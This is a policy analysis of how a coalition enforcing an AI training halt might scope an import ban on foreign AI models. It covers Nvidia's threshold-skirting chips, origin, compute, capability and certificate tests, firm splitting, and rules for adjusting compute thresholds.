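The best-documented case of a company designing products to stay within a government's limit is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly through a threshold on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had told investors in August that $400 million of quarterly sales were at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that the company responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its two best chips with data rates below the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls this "legal circumvention" and gives the reduced rates as 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 300 for the H800.

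The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later Nvidia chip for China, the H20. V3 took more than three times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, so chips that complied with the American limit were good enough for a training run that the treaty would forbid.

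In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to base its chip export controls on total processing performance and performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's size (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Nvidia then designed three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2. Analysts at SemiAnalysis described them as "perfectly straddling the line" and found that one was better than the H100 at running finished models. The Bureau had limited the measures that matter most for training, which left Nvidia free to improve others.

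*‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports a warning that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave in December 2023. If Nvidia redesigned a chip to stay within export limits while still enabling Chinese AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20, one such chip, until April 2025, sixteen months later. By August it was approving sales again, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds.

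The government has since loosened the limit considerably, agreeing in January 2026 to consider exports of the H200 case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, though Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

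Nvidia had plenty of reason to keep redesigning its chips. Its sales to China and Hong Kong were $17.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13% of its revenue, according to Quartz. An AI developer would probably find it easier than Nvidia did to stay just under a limit, because it can train a smaller model or stop a training run early without changing a factory.

The parallel is limited because Washington never asked Nvidia to stop designing faster chips for other customers, so the episode can't show how a company would respond to a demand to halt. Designing a product to stay just within a threshold also isn't necessarily evasion. If an import ban is meant to keep dangerous products out, a weaker product is what the coalition asked for. The history is more worrying for a ban meant to change what developers do at home, and for any ban with a threshold that takes sixteen months to change.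 MIRI's draft treaty lets its technical body change compute thresholds immediately when delay would endanger security, though a council of members can object. An import statute should give the authority that administers it a similar power.

### Pressure through governments

Defenders of a country ban can reply that the comparison should consider the government's decision instead of the developer's. A single developer rarely changes its country's foreign policy by halting, but a government decides on behalf of all its exporters. Suppose the same country has many other AI companies that don't train large models and together earn $9 billion in member markets. By joining, the country would recover $12 billion in exports. Even if halting cost its leading developer $10 billion, the country would be $2 billion better off. A certificate offered only to the developer could not produce this gain.

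Lobbying is also much cheaper than halting. The smaller companies would have $9 billion at stake and nothing to give up, so they would press for ratification. They would not do so if the ban were scoped by compute or capability.

The leading developer's position is less certain, because joining would oblige it to halt. If halting cost it $2 billion a year, it would still gain $1 billion a year from membership, and a campaign that raised the chance of ratification by five percentage points would be worth $50 million a year to it. If halting cost $10 billion a year, it would lose $7 billion a year by joining and would spend heavily to keep its country out. A country ban can therefore lead a holdout's most influential AI company to oppose the agreement, even as it leads the rest of that country's industry to support it.

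Nvidia's experience suggests that a large company can influence its government. The United States relaxed its controls on the H200 after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, AsiaOne reports, although the decision also followed a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. But Huang was asking to sell more, and companies much less often ask their government to restrict them, as a developer lobbying for a halt agreement would.

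Governments also weigh goals other than export earnings, such as independence. By November about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. A government that denies its own companies chips they want for the sake of independence would probably accept losing some software exports too. The argument for pressure through governments is more convincing for a medium-sized country with many software exporters and no leading laboratory. Such a country also endangers the halt least by staying out, though that could change if its developers catch up.

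### What open-weight developers stand to lose

A company that sells a popular hosted service could plausibly earn $3 billion from member markets, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little there. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, paid the developers of their Chinese models nothing. If a developer earns $100 million from member states and a halt would cost it $2 billion, it will refuse to halt under a developer-based test, because complying would preserve only the $100 million.

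Some of these developers don't depend on sales as most companies do. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner reported that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses, with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A company that can lose money for years at its government's expense won't be much troubled by losing a foreign market that brought in little revenue.

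Kyle Chan of Brookings says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the developers who release their model weights for free "still make money in a number of ways". Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, found that these developers use several commercial strategies, but considered the strategies' long-term viability uncertain.

Moonshot is trying to turn foreign use into royalties. The Kimi K3 licence requires large sellers of access to the model to negotiate with Moonshot, and in August the company was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*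 from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Moonshot and the three larger companies had not settled how to count the revenue or audit the tokens sold.

These royalties would have to grow much larger to influence a decision about halting. For Moonshot to receive $3 billion a year at a 30% share, hosts in member states would need to sell $10 billion of Kimi services. If they sold $500 million, it would receive at most $150 million. A ban would also cut off income from Moonshot's own hosted service, which is priced at about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

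The three large cloud companies are American, so a coalition that included the United States could block everything they owed Moonshot. Middle powers acting alone could block only the part that came from customers in their own countries, and the companies would continue to pay the rest.

Royalties also make a ban hard to time. A ban imposed while the models are nearly free costs the developer little and so puts little pressure on it. If the coalition waits until royalties are large, the developer has more to lose, but so do the member companies that have built products on its models. The House committees reached a similar conclusion about buyers, warning that depending on a model can become costly even if adopting it was cheap.

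A government may value foreign use of its country's AI for reasons other than developers' revenue. The House committees noted that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A country ban would reduce that influence across the whole industry, so it might put more pressure on Beijing than the loss of royalties alone would. A developer-based test would put that pressure on a company that may not share its government's ambition.

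### Moving, splitting and retaliation

A ban scoped by product would give member firms a reason to leave the coalition. Suppose a developer inside the coalition has halted its large training runs, at a cost of $2 billion a year. If it moved to a non-member state, it could resume those runs and recover the $2 billion, and it would keep the $3 billion from selling its smaller models to its old customers. Under a country ban or a developer-based test, it would lose the $3 billion if it left.

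MIRI's draft agreement would make it harder to move banned research outside the coalition by forbidding members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist it anywhere. A researcher who emigrated to continue the work could be arrested on returning. That would deter many people, but the coalition would still be better off without an import rule that made it profitable for companies to leave.

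If a country ban defines origin by place of training, a foreign developer can move its large clusters to a member state, accept inspection and sell there. In the example, this pays as long as the move adds less than $1 billion a year to the cost of halting. An ownership test would remove this option, and an incorporation test would give the developer a reason to move only its registered office.

Splitting a firm is mainly a problem for the developer-based test. The company could put its sales and small models into a certified firm and its large training runs into another. Suppose this costs $0.5 billion a year and inspectors have a chance q of discovering it each year, in which case the company loses that year's income from member markets. Its expected payoff is

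3(1 − q) − 0.5 = 2.5 − 3q

Halting honestly is worth 1, so a developer gains more by splitting unless q, the chance that inspectors find the second firm, is above one half. If q is below one half, inspectors would need heavier penalties, such as excluding the whole group for several years.

American export controls have already run into this problem. The Entity List covers only the named parts and subsidiaries of a firm, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some Chinese companies have restructured to avoid it. It mentions Huawei, which sold part of its business in November 2020. After four years of adjusting limits on the chips themselves, Washington added more checks on buyers in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 16 November 2026. The rule covers data centres abroad and requires exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly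 or indirectly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion.

A non-member government could retaliate against any of these bans, but the scope affects who would suffer. A country ban creates a dispute between governments, which can bargain over it. In July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. A non-member with similar control over some material could demand that members suspend the whole ban.

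Action against individual developers also provokes governments. When the US government threatened sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry called the threat "hegemonic behavior" and said the accusations lacked any evidence, in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English. A coalition could answer the complaint about evidence by publishing what its inspectors found.

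Under a developer-based test, however, a developer's own government may retaliate against it for signing. The developer in the example gains only $1 billion a year by halting, so its government could reverse the decision by withdrawing a little more than that in subsidies or state contracts. Loss-making developers that depend on state money would be the easiest to keep from signing.

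## Combining the tests in one rule and trying it on cases

Officials can easily apply a compute threshold, but it misses strong models that took little compute to train. A capability test finds those models but takes weeks. A drafter who applies the threshold first and the capability test second, adding origin and certificates where they help, can keep the slow checks for the few products that need them.

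The following rule is one possible design. It covers models released after the ban begins and assumes the coalition limits its own developers to 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

1. Anyone may sell a model with fewer than 100 million parameters if users can't give it new tasks.
2. Nobody may sell, host or build into a product a model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including the compute behind any model it builds on.
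3. The authority presumes that a model is above this line until its supplier declares the model's parameters, tokens, later training and any other models whose answers it learned from. The supplier must also declare that the developer and its affiliates have trained nothing above the line since the ban began.
4. The authority may test a model below the line. It must bar the model if it is better at AI research, or at another dangerous ability named in the statute, than the best models on sale in member states when the ban began.
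5. If the training took place in a non-member state, the supplier must prove that the declaration is true. If it took place in a member state, the authority must prove that it is false.
6. A developer under verified halt obligations needs no declaration, and may sell any model listed on its certificate even if it is above the compute line. Inspectors may list an older model only if it passes the capability test.

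The supplier is whoever offers the model in the member state. For an open-weight model, that is usually the cloud company that hosts it or the firm that builds it into a product.

### What each layer adds and what it costs

Most products need only the compute test, which a small office could run with declarations and some arithmetic. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also define how to count low-precision operations. A developer reports the total in the number format it used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so it can't shrink the total by changing formats.

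Without the presumption, a supplier could get a model onto the market by saying nothing. The presumption moves most of the cost to suppliers, who must collect records and pay someone to check them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar audit as a way to slow AI development. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. An import authority would instead need the total computing used for one model, but an auditor could probably work out both from the same logs.

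The declaration about other models addresses the incentive problem that arises when a developer can sell small models to member states while training large ones at home. The declaration is easy to check for the leading laboratories, because they advertise their largest models. But it would also keep out harmless small models from any company that trains large ones, such as Alibaba. A coalition that cared only about safety could omit the declaration.

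The capability test covers models that are much more capable than their training compute suggests. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave an example in December, saying that relying on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

This is probably the most expensive layer for the authority. Just Security reported that CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, about one every four months. An import authority would have to work much faster. It could run a short automated test on every model declared near the line and fully evaluate only those that score unusually well. Members could build on the evaluation methods that ten governments already share through an international network.

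MIRI's draft would let the coalition's technical body test models that members train within the limits. If foreign models face the same tests, the coalition can more easily defend those tests in a trade dispute.

Under this rule, a product's origin, meaning the country where it was trained, determines only who has to prove the facts. When a member state's inspectors have watched the training, the authority already has the evidence and can fairly bear the burden of proof. A Taiwanese developer would get the same treatment if Taiwan admitted inspectors without signing the agreement. This part of the rule costs almost nothing to run, but using origin only this way gives up most of the pressure that a country ban puts on governments through their small software exporters.

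Certificates give a developer an incentive to halt, but inspectors must stay on site for as long as a certificate lasts. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. At that rate, a developer with five large data centres would need ten resident inspectors, plus the people who interview its researchers. The coalition could charge the developer for these staff.

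Combining tests also gives lawyers more to argue about. Ord considered a rule with two compute thresholds, one of them for reasoning models, and objected that it would be more complex and have fewer bright lines. That objection applies more strongly to a rule with six clauses. The order of the clauses helps, because officials can allow a spam filter or reject an uncertified frontier model without reaching the difficult clauses.

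### Eight cases

Suppose the ban began on 1 July 2026 and all eight products in the table appeared later. The table uses a simple version of each single test. The origin test bars any product whose developer is based outside the coalition, and the compute line bars any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The capability line bars any model better than the best one on sale on 1 July. The obligations test bars any product whose developer is not under verified halt obligations.

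The translation model has 300 million parameters and comes from a small firm in a non-member state. The two hosted frontier models are identical and only match the best model on sale on 1 July, but only one of their developers accepted halt obligations, which it did after training its model. The member firm's product is built on Kimi K3. A foreign startup used 2 × 10²³ FLOP of its own to train the distilled model, which has 8 billion parameters. The American model is newer and stronger than anything on sale in July.

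| Product | Country of origin | Compute line | Capability line | Verified obligations | Layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on a member state's servers | Barred | Barred | Probably allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Small translation model | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed after a declaration |
| Accounting program with a simple classifier | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
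| Hosted frontier model, developer under verified obligations | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same model, developer not under them | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Member firm's product built on a foreign base model | Depends on the wording | Barred | Depends on the score | Depends on whose obligations count | Barred |
| Small model distilled from a frontier one | Barred | Allowed | Depends on the score | Barred | Depends on the score |
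| American frontier model, United States outside | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The layered rule gives the same results as the compute line alone, except for the certified developer and possibly the distilled model. But the compute column assumes that officials know each model's training compute, which they often wouldn't without the presumption. A coalition short of staff could reasonably start with the small-model exemption, the compute line and the presumption, and add testing and certificates as it hired people.

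**Kimi K3** is almost certainly above the compute line. Even if only one in a hundred of its 2.8 trillion parameters is active, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after training on about six trillion tokens, less than half as many as DeepSeek used for V3. It would probably pass the capability test because it was well behind the leading American models at hacking, although the joint British and American evaluation did not cover AI research.

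A coalition concerned only with what its own residents can do would therefore have little reason to bar Kimi K3, unless it set a lower capability limit for weights that nobody can recall. The layered rule bars the model mainly because Moonshot is under no obligation to stop. The cloud company would have to prove otherwise, and it may know very little. Just Security reports that Microsoft's documentation describes the models the company doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, as not evaluated by Microsoft, and leaves evaluation to the customer. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, so a host could at least ask for training records as part of the deal.

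The wording of an origin test also affects whether it covers Kimi K3 on a local server. MIRI's phrase, AI services "developed in" non-party countries, would cover it. A restriction on importing services from non-members might not, because the company selling the service is local.

**Ordinary software.** The origin and obligations tests ban both the translation model and the accounting program, though pressure is the only purpose that requires banning them. Under the layered rule, the classifier is small enough to need no paperwork. If the accounting program also sends invoices to a hosted language model, that model has to qualify separately.

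The translation model is too large for the automatic exemption, so someone has to file a declaration. The statute should let an app store or a customer file it if the developer doesn't. An official could quickly check the claim that the model falls below the training-compute threshold, because a model with 300 million parameters would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach it.

The two frontier models are the same product, so neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold can separate them. The layered rule admits one and bars the other because its developer may be training a successor.

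In late 2026 no leading developer would qualify for the certificate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes laws requiring outside testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Because a company can accept close inspection without accepting a halt, the certificate has to require both.

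**The member firm's product.** An origin test admits the product unless the statute includes words such as "in whole or in part". An obligations test is just as uncertain, because the halt binds the firm but not Moonshot. Under the layered rule, the authority has to prove which base model the firm used, which it can do from the firm's engineering records. The presumption then applies to the base model, because Moonshot trained it outside the coalition.

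The ban's start date matters a lot in this case. Scher and colleagues accept that members can't prevent people from using open-weight models released before the agreement. Their draft limits further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. A firm that built on an older Qwen model could keep selling its product and adjust it modestly, while a competitor that built on a model released a month after the ban began would have to replace that model.

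The **distilled model** is well below the line for training compute, but much of its ability may come from the frontier model whose answers it learned from. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through repeated distillation. Its neural network guided a search through many possible moves, and was then trained to predict what the search would choose. Repeating this made the network stronger without making it larger.

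Under the layered rule, a declaration that mentions distillation is a reason to test the model, which is more defensible than barring it automatically because of the tenfold multiplier. If a frontier laboratory had made the distilled model itself, the model would fail at the declaration, because the laboratory also trains larger models.

All the tests would bar the American model, though of all the cases, this ban would hurt a coalition of middle powers the most. Raising the compute line to 10²⁶ FLOP would admit some American models, but the capability test in the layered rule would still bar this one.

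The start date would let members keep the American models already on sale, but perhaps not for long, because these are hosted services and their providers can retire old versions at any time. Open-weight models from before the ban would remain available indefinitely, and the best of those are mostly Chinese. After a few years, a rule that treats the United States and China alike could leave members depending mainly on old Chinese models. Members could try to avoid this by paying American developers to keep fixed versions running, preferably in data centres inside the coalition.

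### Changing the lines

A compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve, and somebody needs the power to lower it quickly. MIRI's draft gives that power to the Director-General, who heads the coalition's technical body. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that members must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research.

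Under the treaty text, such a change lasts for thirty days and then lapses unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto the approval. The council would begin with only the United States and China. If the Director-General lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1 March and the two governments had not both approved the change by the end of the month, the threshold would return to 10²⁴. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions in general, so one government could probably end the change sooner. MIRI's companion post describes such a change as "effective for 30 days unless the Council objects", which could wrongly suggest that it stands if nobody complains.

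The arrangement protects members from an overconfident official, but it works less well for an import ban. A government that depends on trade with a non-member could restore the old line by doing nothing. Approval would also be much harder to get in a larger group. If each member has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 90% with two members but only about 36% with twenty.

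An import statute could instead treat lowering and raising the line differently. The head of the authority could lower it immediately, and the change would stand for a year unless a majority of members cancelled it within thirty days. The authority would publish its evidence, and an outside panel would review it before any renewal. A line set too low would keep some products off the market for a few weeks or months, while a line set too high could lead members to admit open-weight models that they could never recall. But in their notes on amending the treaty, Scher and colleagues reasonably worry about "overzealous actors" who might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

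Raising the line should require the members' approval and a reason other than the passage of time. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist under which laboratories would commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A coalition could adopt the same condition for its import line.

Most changes won't be emergencies. Under MIRI's treaty, all members would meet to review it only every three years, although the technical body could propose new thresholds at any time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 27-fold between conferences. Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold yearly fall, or 216-fold between conferences. An import authority should therefore review its compute threshold every three months. To keep the threshold at the same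 level of ability, it would have to lower it by about 24% each quarter at the threefold rate, or 36% at the sixfold rate.

The authority could test the models that developers declare just below the line and compare them with the best models from the day the ban began, rather than rely on those averages. If the gap was closing, it would lower the line. It should also retest the old models whenever it adopts better testing tools. Otherwise, new models would score higher just because of the tools, and the rule would become stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. For hosted models, the authority would need to get the provider to keep the old version available to testers.

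Each reduction in the threshold will create new opponents. McCandlish expects the 10²⁵ line that Anthropic proposed in June to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. David Sacks objected in October that a bill with that line would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point, and a falling line would reach smaller companies sooner. Publishing the expected reductions a year ahead would give companies time to adapt and make each cut harder to lobby against, but developers could also use the schedule to keep their next model just under the line.

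### Signs that the scope is failing

The authority should publish figures every quarter that would show whether the ban covers the wrong products. One should be the share of computing time on barred models that is used under exemption licences. Hosts already record computing time, and it measures use better than the number of licences does, because one licence for a cloud company can cover more use than a thousand for university laboratories. If that share were a fifth, either the licences would be too easy to get or the ban would be removing something users can't replace. If most of the licences were for the same model, the authority should test that model again.

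Products will probably also gather just below the line, as Nvidia's chips did. Suppose developers declare five models between 8 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and forty between 9 × 10²³ and 10²⁴. This is partly what the coalition wanted, because developers are training smaller models. But if the forty perform as well as models that took far more compute, auditors should examine a few of the developers' records. If the declarations are true, methods have improved and the line is too high. If they are false, the authority needs better audits and heavier penalties. Officials should look for the same pattern just under 100 million parameters, where a company might split one large model into several small ones.

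Complaints are a poor guide to how much harmless software the ban blocks. A small foreign developer who loses a few hundred customers may not appeal, and an app store may remove doubtful products without waiting for an order. Officials could instead count the parameters in a random sample of 200 products that suppliers withdrew or never declared. If 150 of them contained only small models built for one fixed task, the exemption would be failing even if nobody had complained. Successful appeals are still useful evidence, particularly when many concern the same kind of product.

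Testing queues can make the ban much broader than its drafters intended. The three American government assessments of Chinese models in mid-2026 appeared an average of 21 days after each model's announcement. At that pace, one team could evaluate about 17 models a year. If 50 models a year needed a full evaluation and the authority had two teams, 15 would still be waiting after the first year, and a newly submitted model would wait about five months. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so people might be able to download a model with similar abilities before the authority had decided whether to admit the hosted one.
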